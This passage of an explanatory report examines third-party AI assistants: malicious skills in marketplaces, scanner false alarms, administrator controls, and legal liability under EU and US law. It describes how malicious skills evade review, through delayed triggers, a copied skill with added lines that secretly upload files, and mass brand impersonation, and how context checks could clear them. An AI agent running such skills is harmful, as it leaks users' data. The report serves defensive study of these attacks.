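| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 skills | Malicious, careless or risky patterns | 26.1% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 skills | At least one critical problem | 13.4% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 skills | Malice confirmed by hand | 1.9% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 skills | Malice confirmed by a test run and by hand | 0.16% |
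| Holzbauer and colleagues | SkillsDirectory, Skills.sh and ClawHub | Skills that the marketplace's scanners flagged | 6%, 23% and 46.8% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 2,887 flagged cases | Still suspicious after a check of the surrounding project | 0.52% |

All of these figures can be true, because many skills have a weakness that an attacker could exploit, few have a malicious author, and a scanner may flag a skill that has neither problem. The bottom row is a share of alarms, so it can't be compared directly with the shares of whole collections above it.

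The share of confirmed malicious skills on ClawHub was about 12 times the share in the larger collection. Criminals were running a malware campaign at the time against users of OpenClaw, the AI agent that ClawHub serves.

Much of the gap between 6% and 46.8% probably comes from which scanners were used. On ClawHub, the marketplace's own scanner flagged 41.9% of the skills it examined, while Cisco's flagged 16.7%. The three scanners on Skills.sh each flagged between 3.8% and 13.8% of skills, but together they flagged 19.3%. Holzbauer and colleagues also looked at 27,111 skills that five scanners had all examined. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of these, but 72% of those were flagged by only one scanner, and all five flagged only 33.

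The 157 malicious skills are a minimum. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran each program for at most 60 seconds, so they could have missed any that waited longer to act. They re-examined 413 of the suspicious skills they hadn't confirmed as malicious and judged that 93.2% contained triggers the test hadn't set off. If that share held for all the unconfirmed skills, and every skill with such triggers was malicious, the total would be about 4,000, or 4% of the collection. But the researchers never saw these skills do any harm, and a skill can have an innocent reason to act only under certain conditions.

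### What the surrounding project reveals

Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that scanners raised many false alarms because they examined each skill in isolation. A skill that reads passwords and contacts an outside server makes sense in a project for managing cloud servers, though it looks dangerous by itself. For skills that two scanners had both flagged, the researchers used a language model to assess whether the skill fitted its GitHub project and whether the project itself seemed malicious. They gave the model extracts from the project, including its description and up to three files. Only 15 of the 2,887 cases remained suspicious. Each check cost about one cent, which a marketplace could easily afford.

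This is good evidence that many alarms were false, but the method could also clear real attacks. A case stayed suspicious only if the skill matched its project and the project looked bad. A malicious skill in an otherwise innocent project could therefore pass. Liu, Chen and colleagues had found a similar case, a copy of a legitimate presentation skill with three added lines that made it secretly upload the user's files. An attacker can also write a reassuring project description.

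Two reviewers manually checked only 18 of the flagged projects and judged them all harmless. But even if 15% of the flagged projects had been malicious, a sample of 18 would have had about a 5% chance of containing none. The researchers also had to leave out ClawHub, where scanners had flagged the largest share of skills, because its skills had no GitHub project to examine.

### Why most alarms can be false

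Even an accurate scanner will raise mostly false alarms if malicious skills are rare. Take the collection of 98,380 skills and assume that exactly 157 are malicious. Now imagine a scanner that catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones:

True alarms: 0.95 × 157 ≈ 149
False alarms: 0.05 × 98,223 ≈ 4,911
Share of alarms that are right: 149 ÷ (149 + 4,911) ≈ 3%

The scanner correctly classifies 95% of malicious skills and 95% of harmless ones, yet about 97% of its alarms are false because harmless skills outnumber malicious ones by more than 600 to one. Catching every malicious skill would raise the share of correct alarms to only 3.1%. To make half the alarms correct, the developers would have to cut the share of harmless skills it flags from 5% to about 0.15%.

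Real scanners can do worse than the imaginary one. Liu, Chen and colleagues estimate that at most 1.1% of the alarms from Cisco's scanner were correct, even if it caught every malicious skill. It wrongly flagged sample code in documentation and made-up access keys in test files as leaked credentials, as well as routine commands for clearing out old files. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that their detectors for critical problems flagged none of the 100 most popular skills on Skills.sh. That is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless skills would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 100. A 3% rate would produce more than 2,900 false alarms in the larger collection.

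The share of alarms that are correct also depends heavily on how many skills are malicious. If all of the roughly 4,000 skills with possible hidden triggers were malicious, about 45% of the hypothetical scanner's alarms would be correct. To judge how likely an alarm is to be correct, a platform needs both the scanner's accuracy and a good estimate of how common attacks are among the skills it receives.

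People could sort the true alarms from the false ones, but the reviewers who labelled skills for Liu, Wang and colleagues spent 15 to 30 minutes on each skill. At that pace, one person would need between 1,265 and 2,530 hours to review the 5,060 alarms in the example. A second automated check with the same accuracy could reduce the work if its mistakes were unrelated to the first scanner's. About 37% of the remaining alarms would then be correct, and the second check would miss only about seven of the 149 malicious skills the first had caught.

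Comparing skills with one another can also help. The publisher of the 85 brand impersonations used the same 26 lines in each, so a reviewer who recognised one could have found the rest with a text search. OpenAI's identity checks should make such mass impersonation harder, since the directory would show the same verified developer beside all 85 brands.

False alarms also affect honest developers. To limit the harm, OpenAI holds only the flagged tool in a published plugin and lets other changes go live. For new plugins, it lets developers send some unresolved findings to the review team instead of requiring them to pass the scan first. This protects developers from some of the scanner's mistakes but gives reviewers more alarms to examine.

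## Controls after an assistant is published

Even a good review before listing misses some problems, and others appear only in use. Once an assistant is live, the platform can change or remove it, and an organisation's administrators can restrict it for their own members. The builder can rewrite it, but often doesn't know that anything has gone wrong.

### What OpenAI can do

OpenAI's broadest controls are the model's safety training and any filters the company runs around it. These work in every conversation, whether or not anyone has complained about the assistant. In August 2026 OpenAI added a stricter mode for teenagers, which it tries to apply to all young users automatically (Bonifacic, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*, 2026). The mode is meant to filter out content that promotes self-harm, violence or eating disorders (Koh, *mandate age checks on ai chatbots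 to protect minors*, 2026). OpenAI's system estimates who is under 18, so it will presumably miss some teenagers and restrict some adults. Age-based rules take priority over a builder's instructions, so a builder shouldn't be able to switch them off.

General filters can't detect a failure that matters only for one assistant. For example, if a maths teacher builds a homework tutor to withhold answers and it gives one anyway, a general filter won't flag it, because the answer to a maths problem is harmless almost everywhere else.

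User reports can catch such failures only if the user notices and objects. A pupil who gets the answer is unlikely to complain, and so is a student whose essay gets past an AI detector. A patient may not realise that a diagnosis is wrong. The most popular rule-breaking GPT that Shen and colleagues found had about 300,000 conversations, so either few of its users reported it or OpenAI didn't act on their reports. Reporting many GPTs is also slow, because OpenAI's form takes one at a time.

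If OpenAI confirms a violation, it can remove the assistant or ban the builder's account. After a removal, the builder can try again, as at least five builders in Shen and colleagues' data did. A ban affects everything the builder has made. Banning the person who published 690 medical GPTs over one bad GPT would also remove the other 689, some of which may be useful. Banned builders can try to return under another name, but the identity checks for public plugins should make this harder.

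### What administrators can do

Suppose a charity has an Enterprise workspace, and some of its staff want to book trips with the travel company's GPT. According to OpenAI, the charity's administrators can let members use any third-party GPT, only those a workspace owner has approved, or none. They can set different rules for different roles, such as giving access to the events team but not to volunteers. They also decide who may create or edit GPTs, and whether members may share them only with invited people, with the whole workspace or more widely.

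Workspace owners can restrict actions to a list of approved domains. If the list is empty, GPTs made in the workspace can't use actions. This rule is cautious because owners don't have to predict which services might be dangerous. Approving a domain also approves its subdomains, which is convenient if the organization owns the domain but risky if it belongs to a hosting company that gives every customer a subdomain.

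The list and the switch for apps cover only GPTs created in the workspace. The charity could therefore stop its staff from connecting the GPTs they build to anything, and the travel company's GPT could still send staff details to the company's booking service. The charity's main protection is the decision to approve that GPT, so whoever decides needs to check what the GPT's actions collect.

Administrators can inspect the charity's own GPTs more easily. A builder can let a colleague chat with a GPT, view its settings or edit it. A colleague who can only view the settings can read the configuration without having to extract it, and can't change it. Workspace analytics show how much people use GPTs, which could help the charity decide which ones to check first. If a complaint comes in, the charity can also read the conversations through the Compliance Platform.

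### The defaults for plugins

The 2026 plugins have different permissions. According to OpenAI, members of Enterprise workspaces can use plugins by default, but need an administrator's permission to upload them or create ones that use MCP servers. Members need a further permission to share a plugin with colleagues, and another to publish it in the workspace's directory. New workspace plugins start out private.

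OpenAI has reviewed the plugins in its public directory, so it makes some sense to treat them as safer than a file an employee found online. An MCP server needs particular care because it can receive data from the workspace. These defaults still expose the charity's staff to third-party instructions from the first day, and an administrator who wants to approve each plugin before staff can use it has to change the settings.

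Administrators can also install a plugin automatically for everyone in the workspace or, in Enterprise and Edu workspaces, for particular roles. An employee may then get an answer shaped by a plugin they did not install or ask for.

Switching a plugin off can be more complicated than switching it on, because plugins and their apps have separate controls. If the travel company's server started leaking data, the charity might disable the plugin but leave the app connected. Disabling the app would stop every plugin that depends on it, which could interrupt other people's work. Skills that don't need the app might keep running. OpenAI advises administrators to check what else uses an app before disabling it.

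Administrators can export a list of public plugins with their developers, versions and verification status. But the list may be up to 48 hours old and leaves out plugins made in the workspace, so it's more useful for a monthly review than for an emergency.

Organisations can also import a collection of plugins from GitHub and have ChatGPT update it every day. This saves work, but anyone who can change the GitHub project can change what the charity's staff use the next day. The charity could reduce the risk by keeping its own private copy and checking changes before adding them.

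Smaller organisations using Business workspaces get less precise controls than those using Enterprise or Edu workspaces. Business administrators can make a plugin available only to everyone or to nobody, while Enterprise and Edu administrators can set access by role. Apps are also on by default in Business workspaces, whereas new Enterprise and Edu workspaces start with only a selected set enabled.

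### Approval for workspace agents

A workspace agent can run on a schedule, so nobody may be there to notice a mistake. OpenAI lets the agent's builder require it to ask for permission before sensitive steps, and gives the examples of sending an email, editing a spreadsheet and adding a calendar event. This is optional, so an agent may not ask about a risk that its builder didn't think of.

Approval works best when it is rare. Suppose the library has an agent that emails people about overdue books every Friday. If a librarian has to approve 200 emails one at a time, she'll probably stop reading them. She would be more likely to catch a mistake if the agent asked her to approve the list of recipients and one sample message. Waiting for her approval would also take away some of the benefit of running the agent overnight.

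Administrators can decide which groups of users may use, build or share agents, and which tools and actions each group may connect. They can see every agent's configuration, updates and runs through OpenAI's Compliance API. They can also suspend an agent that causes problems and, if the cause is unclear, investigate afterwards.

The record of runs is particularly important because agents have memory, and OpenAI expects them to improve as people correct them in conversation. An agent's behavior can therefore change without anyone editing its configuration. A bad correction could presumably persist just like a good one, and an administrator who compared only the written instructions might miss it.

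### Failures that builders can't see

When a plugin isn't available in a managed workspace, OpenAI tells the user to ask the administrator. People with personal accounts have no administrator, so they have to check the plan's requirements or contact OpenAI support. They also have to decide for themselves whether to trust a plugin's developer, which apps to connect, and whether to report a bad answer. The charity can assign those decisions to someone with time and training.

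Builders, by contrast, may know exactly how an assistant should behave but can't read the conversations in which it fails. Suppose the homework tutor gives away the answer in 2% of conversations. If the teacher tests it in 20 conversations before publishing it, she has about a 67% chance of seeing no failures. If pupils then have 1,000 conversations with it, which she can't read, it will give away the answer in about 20 of them.

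Builders of workspace agents get slightly more information, since OpenAI shows them how many runs an agent has completed and how many people use it. They can learn little about quality from these numbers, because a run counts even if the agent sends the wrong report.

OpenAI could help builders without giving them access to private conversations. It holds the instructions and the replies, and it already uses models to grade how well other models follow its rules. It could have a model check a sample of a GPT's replies against the builder's instructions and tell the teacher that her rule against giving answers had failed in about 2% of them. The grader would make mistakes, and OpenAI would have to withhold results for assistants with very few users, since a teacher with three pupils could guess whose conversation the rule had failed in. But even with a rough figure, she would know that she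 needed to rewrite the rule.

### How Google and Character.AI divide control

Google's closest equivalent to a custom GPT is a Gem, a version of its Gemini assistant with added instructions and files. According to Google's *Introducing Gems sharing in the Gemini app, including admin controls* (2025), sharing is on by default for organisations, and their Google Drive sharing settings also apply to Gems, so employees who can share documents outside the organisation can share Gems outside it too. Administrators don't have to learn a new system, but those who allowed outside sharing years ago for spreadsheets may not have considered whether to allow it for assistants.

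Someone with a personal account can make a Gem public, so that anyone can find it through Google Search and use it without signing in. Google's *Share a Gem from Gemini Apps* explains how to choose who has access but doesn't mention any review before a Gem becomes public. Google relies more on removing Gems after publication. It may remove a Gem when its systems detect a "possible violation" of its terms, according to Google's *Use Gems in Gemini Apps*. That wording lets Google act quickly on suspicion, at the risk of removing harmless Gems.

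Google also lets everyone with access to a Gem read its instructions and uploaded files, and tells owners not to share it with anyone who shouldn't see them. The maths teacher couldn't hide an answer key in a Gem she shared with her pupils, but she would know that from the start, unlike a builder who relies on a GPT to hide one.

Google is also retiring Gems. It announced on 30 September 2026 that skills would replace them (Tokuno, 2026, *Let skills in Gemini tackle your most repetitive tasks*). Gems on personal accounts became read-only on 17 November and will disappear on 17 December (Siddiqui, 2026, *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills as Gems retire*). The dates for organisations are later, 1 March 2027 for businesses and 1 June for education (McNeal, 2026, *Google maps out transition plan to replace Gemini Gems with Skills*). Google describes these as the earliest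 possible dates, according to *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*, a guide for communications teams by Comms With AI. The guide reports no sign that Microsoft was retiring anything on Copilot, which now accepts skill files too.

A person who receives a Gemini skill can review it before installing it, and Gemini can then use it automatically. If the skill includes files from Google Drive, it always uses their latest versions, so the owner can change them after the recipient has reviewed the skill. Skills can't yet use some tools that Gems had, such as Canvas and Deep Research, which limits both their usefulness and the damage they can do.

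Google's controls for organisations vary by product. In Workspace Studio, its tool for automating office work, administrators can turn skills off and see logs of who creates, edits, shares and runs them (Google's *Allow people to use skills in Studio and Gemini in Workspace*). They can also control sharing outside the organisation, which matters because a shared link gives the recipient a copy of the skill, including any text, email addresses and file links the owner entered (Google's *Allow people to share skills externally*). The recipient still needs permission to open the files.

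Gemini Enterprise, a separate product, has stricter controls. Skills are off by default, and administrators can require approval for every shared skill, according to Google's *Manage skills*. An organisation that uses several of these products has to check the settings in each. Skills don't sync between the Gemini app and Workspace, so an employee may have two copies of the same skill under different rules.

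Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional and other characters, placed its main restriction on young users rather than on builders. Anyone can create a chatbot on the service, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Since 25 November 2025, Character.AI has barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with the characters. They can still use characters to make videos, stories and streams, and parents can see reports on their child's activity and time spent. Fortune (2025) reported that the company announced the ban after several lawsuits, along with a new system for estimating users' ages.

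Character.AI was bankrupt by October 2026, according to *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). A dispute followed over who could buy its users' chats, and state attorneys general wanted any buyer to honour users' opt-outs. They cited 2.1 million US accounts whose owners had declared themselves under 18, according to *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026). Conversations on any platform may similarly pass to a new owner, even if builders can't read them.

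| Product | Who can publish | Main checks | Tools and features | Young users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's custom GPTs | Owners of existing GPTs, until retirement | Automated and human review, user reports | Apps or actions, and OpenAI's own tools | No GPTs aimed at under-13s; stricter mode for teenagers |
| OpenAI's 2026 plugins | Verified developers; within a workspace, members with permission | Review before public listing, daily server scans | Skills and apps | Public plugins must suit users aged 13 and over |
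| Google's Gems | Owners, within any limits set by their organisation | Possible removal after automated detection | Files and tools such as Canvas and Deep Research | Schools can turn sharing off |
| Google's skills | Users, within any limits set by their organisation | Recipient's review; administrator approval if Gemini Enterprise requires it | Files, but not Canvas or Deep Research | Under-18s can't create or share them in Workspace Studio |
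| Character.AI, before its bankruptcy | Anyone | Adult-content filters in search | Characters for chat, videos, stories and streams | No open-ended chat for under-18s |

### Weighing strict control against openness

Strict controls are hardest on small builders. Even after OpenAI's review, the travel company may have to persuade each customer's administrator to allow its plugin. A large hotel chain can employ someone to answer the administrators' security questions, but the travel company may give up. An administrator with no time for reviews may approve only famous brands, even if the small company's plugin collects less data.

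Users lose useful assistants through these controls, and they can lose privacy too. The charity can read a conversation to find out why a GPT gave bad advice, but staff who know this may avoid asking about a health problem or a dispute with a manager. Letting users read an assistant's instructions, as they can with a Gem, avoids some of this oversight but leaves more of the checking to them. Readable instructions help careful users, but most people probably won't read them before asking a question.

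The same disagreement is sharper over children. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, opposes blanket bans and age verification. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, so that children keep access to useful tools. In *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that voluntary commitments aren't enough and calls for binding duties. A ban on open-ended chat would also keep a 14-year-old from a good homework tutor, but parental controls do little for a child whose parents never turn them on.

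Platforms don't need to apply the same controls to every assistant. A skill that only formats letters could be shared almost as freely as a Gem, because the harm from a faulty one is mostly limited to badly formatted letters. An assistant that can read private files and send messages warrants a review, a list of permitted domains and approval before sensitive steps. But even a companion character with no outside connections can harm a lonely teenager, so platforms also have to consider who will use an assistant and what they are likely to use it for.

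## Who is legally answerable for a third party's assistant

Suppose a recruitment consultant in Dublin publishes a GPT that scores applicants' CVs against a job description. A warehouse company uses it to draw up a shortlist, and it gives a low score to a well-qualified woman who took two years off work to look after a child. The consultant wrote the instructions, OpenAI's model produced the score, and the company relied on it. Several laws affect which of the three is legally answerable for the result, but legislators wrote most of those laws with other products in mind.

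### What builders agree to

Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the builder is "solely responsible" for a GPT's content, actions and configuration, and for any output based on them. That arguably includes every score the consultant's GPT gives, since its instructions shape them all. The builder must also keep the published description accurate. OpenAI can remove a GPT at any time without notice. It tells users to use only GPTs they "know and trust".

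The clause on responsibility begins "as between you and OpenAI", so it divides responsibility only between the consultant and OpenAI. The rejected applicant never agreed to it. If she sued OpenAI, the company might use the clause to recover money from the consultant, but couldn't use it to defeat her claim.

Some builders also give OpenAI an indemnity, a promise to cover its losses and legal costs if someone else sues. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, require this of businesses but not of individuals. But anyone who creates an action also accepts OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025), whose indemnity makes no exception for individuals. Those terms cap OpenAI's total liability to the developer at $100 and free it from any obligation to monitor apps. A hobbyist who connects a GPT to a small web service therefore takes on more legal risk than one who only writes instructions.

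OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* give private users more protection. OpenAI promises them reasonable skill and care, accepts some responsibility for foreseeable losses, and leaves their consumer rights intact. For business use, an addendum restores the indemnity and caps OpenAI's liability at $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater. The consultant's GPT is a business tool, so the addendum would probably apply.

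Both sets of terms for individuals forbid using output about a person to make important decisions about them, including employment decisions. OpenAI's usage policies are less strict. They prohibit automating high-stakes steps in employment without human review, and separately prohibit classifying people by personal traits. If the warehouse company used a personal account, it probably broke its contract as soon as it relied on the score. With a business account, more would depend on whether a recruiter looked at the applicants the GPT had marked down.

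### The hiring GPT under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, but personal, non-professional use doesn't count. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls them developers and users, but a provider need not have trained a model.

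The Act lists filtering job applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk uses. It exempts systems that do some minor or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people, and scoring individual applicants would normally count as profiling.

The consultant is probably the provider, because he published a hiring tool under his own name, which seems to fit the definition directly. Arguing that the GPT is only ChatGPT with different settings wouldn't help him much, because under Article 25 a person who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk also becomes its provider. Promotional material helps to establish the intended purpose, so a store description such as "ranks applicants from their CVs" would be evidence against him.

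The warehouse company is the deployer. If it had built the GPT for its own hiring, it would be both provider and deployer.

OpenAI remains the provider of the underlying model and has separate duties, including giving technical information to those who build on it. It might also be a distributor of the hiring GPT, since its store makes the GPT available in the EU. Before offering a high-risk system, distributors must check for certain paperwork, such as the CE mark showing that the system meets EU rules. No court has had to decide whether a store for configured assistants counts as a distributor, because the high-risk duties don't apply yet.

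The consultant would struggle to carry out some of a provider's main duties.

| Provider's duty | What the consultant can do |
|---|---|
| Explain the system's purpose and limits | Write this in the description and in guidance for employers |
| Test its accuracy | Test it on sample CVs, though OpenAI may later change the model |
| Make sure the system records its operation | Rely on OpenAI, which holds the conversations |
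| Allow for human oversight | Tell the GPT to give reasons for each score |
| Monitor performance after release | Ask employers for feedback, since he can't read their chats |

When someone becomes a provider by changing a system's purpose, Article 25 requires the original provider to cooperate and supply necessary information, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The ban on employment decisions in OpenAI's terms for individuals might be clear enough, but its usage policies allow such uses with human review, which suggests otherwise. The consultant could end up with a provider's duties and no right to the information he needs to fulfil them. A regulator might reply that he shouldn't have published the GPT, which is fair for a hiring tool.

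The warehouse company would have duties too. It would have to follow the consultant's guidance, assign a competent person to oversee the system, and tell applicants that it was using AI to help make decisions about them.

All of this was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date for employment systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. AI built into products already covered by EU safety law has until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. OpenAI's standard retirement date for custom GPTs is almost a year before the first of these deadlines, so the duties are more likely to matter for a plugin with the same instructions. The European Commission has also issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

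Despite the delay, the applicant can still seek compensation under discrimination or data protection law, since both already apply. She would have to use those laws even without the delay, because the AI Act relies mainly on regulators and fines.

### The store under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on services that carry other people's content. A hosting service stores information at a user's request. It isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, as long as it acts promptly once it finds out. EU countries can't require it to monitor everything it stores. An online platform is a hosting service that also makes the information public, and it has extra duties, such as handling complaints about removals.

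Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that public custom GPTs meet both definitions because builders upload instructions and files for OpenAI to store, and any registered user can open the result. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that replies are different because the model produces them. On this reading, the consultant's store description is hosted content but the applicant's score isn't. OpenAI wouldn't automatically be liable for the score, but it would have to defend itself without the hosting exemption.

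OpenAI seems to accept that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the GPT store. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists the catalogue of GPTs among the services it reports on. It also states that OpenAI received no orders from EU governments under the DSA that year.

The previous year's report describes OpenAI's control over GPTs in unusual detail. OpenAI ran automated checks when a builder first made a GPT shareable and again when the builder submitted it to the store. Separate software looked for GPTs that impersonated known brands. If OpenAI found a problem, it could keep a GPT off the store's front page, remove it from the store, or block everyone except its builder from using it.

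A host doesn't lose its exemption just by making such checks. But Lorente and Gardhouse cite a ruling by the EU's highest court that a service can lose the exemption by leaving its neutral position, for instance by promoting users' content. OpenAI picked some GPTs to feature in its store, so it may have had weaker protection for those than for the thousands that users could find only by searching.

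The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with extra duties, including assessing and reducing risks from illegal content and harm to minors. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search feature had 159.1 million, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

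It is less clear what the designation means for assistants that third parties build. The Commission hasn't designated the GPT store as a very large platform, and the number of Europeans who use GPTs is unknown. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision doesn't seem to separate ChatGPT's functions. They think ordinary chat may be a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess along with those of search. If so, the same argument could cover plugins, which add third parties' instructions to ordinary chat.

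Vermeulen and Lemoine expect that the designation will also let approved researchers request data from OpenAI for work on systemic risks. The data could answer questions that outsiders have had to guess at, such as how many people used a GPT before OpenAI removed it. Rodriguez and colleagues had to break OpenAI's terms to test GPTs in bulk, and access to data wouldn't give researchers permission to send thousands of test messages.

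### Section 230 and replies the platform's model writes

American platforms rely on Section 230, a 1996 provision under which a court can't treat an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". This gives the platform a fairly strong defense if a builder writes something defamatory in a GPT's description. But the definition of a content provider includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. If OpenAI's model writes the defamatory sentence, OpenAI appears to be at least partly responsible for creating it.

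OpenAI could reply that its model only processes what builders and users supply, much as a search engine produces extracts from websites. This argument is most convincing when a GPT repeats a paragraph from a knowledge file word for word, and much less convincing when the model invents an accusation that appears in neither the file nor the user's question. Many cases would fall in between, such as when a builder tells a GPT to mock local politicians and the model makes up the details.

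Courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects AI-generated content. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that it might not. The Court then decided the case without ruling on Section 230, so his remark is only a hint.

Social media companies can blame harm on third-party content more easily than OpenAI, which could hardly describe a conversation with its own model that way. In June 2026 Meta asked a Los Angeles judge to throw out a verdict against it for harming a young woman's mental health, arguing that she was addicted to third-party content and not to the platforms themselves (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*).

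### Companion chatbots

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* came close to testing who is responsible for a character that a user creates on a company's platform. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, where anyone could create a character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October, but not the person who had created the character.

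Character Technologies sought dismissal mainly on free speech grounds. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment. She also allowed product liability claims insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. This distinction is useful for third-party assistants, because a platform can't rely on the fact that an outsider wrote the character's personality to answer a complaint about missing age checks or a model that encourages self-harm.

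In January 2026, before the case reached a jury, the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The ruling therefore shows that such a claim can survive an early motion to dismiss, but other courts don't have to follow it.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about companion chatbots. The FTC asked how the companies tested for harm to children, made money from engagement, and developed and approved characters. The last question matters for third-party assistants because a company that approves a character finds it harder to call itself a passive host. The orders were part of a study and didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. The FTC took almost four years to publish its report on similar, earlier orders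 to social media and video companies.

California has gone further with SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to operators, meaning those who make a companion chatbot platform available to people in the state. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

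The operator of a GPT that plays a girlfriend would most naturally be OpenAI, which runs the platform, though a court might decide that the builder is an operator too. The law may not cover such a GPT, because it applies only to companion chatbots that can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. A GPT doesn't remember earlier chats, although a user can return to an old one. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, so the travel company's hotel finder would probably be exempt.

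### Why AI marketplaces are hard to moderate

European and American hosting rules were first written for content such as posts and videos, which a moderator can look at and judge. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, explain why this approach works badly for sites where people share AI models. They studied Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers share models and code, and Civitai, which specialises in models that generate images.

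They mainly argue that a model can both contain content and be an open-ended tool. An image model might reproduce a real person's face, which makes it resemble an illegal picture. But it might also produce millions of pictures that nobody has yet requested, most of them harmless. A moderator who inspects the file can't see those pictures, and the uploader may not know what others will make with it. Once someone downloads the model, the marketplace can't see how they use it or take it back.

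Gorwa and Veale describe several partial remedies. Marketplaces can restrict who may download a model, scan uploads automatically, develop their policies in public, and attach licences that forbid certain uses. A licence does little against someone who intends to break it, and restricting downloads can also keep out researchers. Gorwa and Veale still see marketplaces as a useful place for regulators to intervene, provided the marketplaces commit enough resources and treat uploaders fairly.

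Part of this argument applies to custom GPTs. The consultant's GPT is a tool as well as a piece of text, and nobody could predict every score it might give by reading its instructions. Its effects also depend on how recruiters use the scores. OpenAI can see that the GPT gave an applicant 4 out of 10, but not whether a recruiter ignored the score or rejected her because of it.

Users don't download custom GPTs, so OpenAI keeps powers over them that Hugging Face loses over a model once someone has downloaded it. OpenAI therefore can't argue, as a marketplace for downloads might, that the assistant is beyond its control.

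Although OpenAI can see every conversation, it doesn't necessarily read them all, and few users would want it to try. A patient who asks a medical GPT about an infection has an interest in privacy as well as accuracy.

Plugins bring back some of the difficulty that Gorwa and Veale describe, because OpenAI can't see what happens on a developer's server. OpenAI should therefore be less responsible for that server than for what its own model writes.

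### Where responsibility should fall

The best argument for holding the builder responsible is that the builder chooses what the assistant is for. OpenAI didn't decide to score job applicants, and it couldn't have assessed the needs of every profession that somebody built a GPT for. People don't blame the maker of spreadsheet software when an employer uses the software to add up scores that penalise mothers. If the platform were liable for every builder's bad decisions, it might admit only large companies with good lawyers, and the library and the maths teacher would lose their assistants.

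Holding the builder liable works well for things builders control, such as a misleading description, a stolen textbook or an action that requests passwords, but badly for the model's failures, which builders can neither see nor correct. A builder may also have no money to pay a claim.

Those weaknesses make up much of the case for holding the platform responsible. Most of the failures that Rodriguez and colleagues found were already in the underlying model, which only OpenAI can change. OpenAI also profits from the service and can insure itself more easily than a hobbyist can. But holding OpenAI fully responsible would give it a reason to read more conversations, and would let careless builders leave someone else to pay for their mistakes.

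Sharing responsibility is more persuasive than holding one party liable, because the cause of a harm is often unclear at first. Suppose a warehouse company scores job applicants with a consultant's custom GPT, which deducts points from one applicant for a career break. If the consultant told the GPT to do this, he is mainly at fault. If his instructions were neutral and the model deducted the points anyway, OpenAI had the better chance to prevent it. If he warned employers to review every low score and the company didn't, the company should bear much of the blame. The applicant can't tell which of these happened because she hasn't seen the instructions or the conversation. She should be able to claim compensation from any party that contributed, and the parties should then divide the cost according to what each controlled.

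If three parties share a duty, each may rely on the others to carry it out. A law could reduce this risk by giving each of them specific tasks, as the AI Act partly does, and by requiring OpenAI to preserve the evidence when someone complains. It would also have to limit OpenAI's indemnities. Otherwise, if a court held OpenAI responsible for a fault in its model, OpenAI could make the consultant pay.
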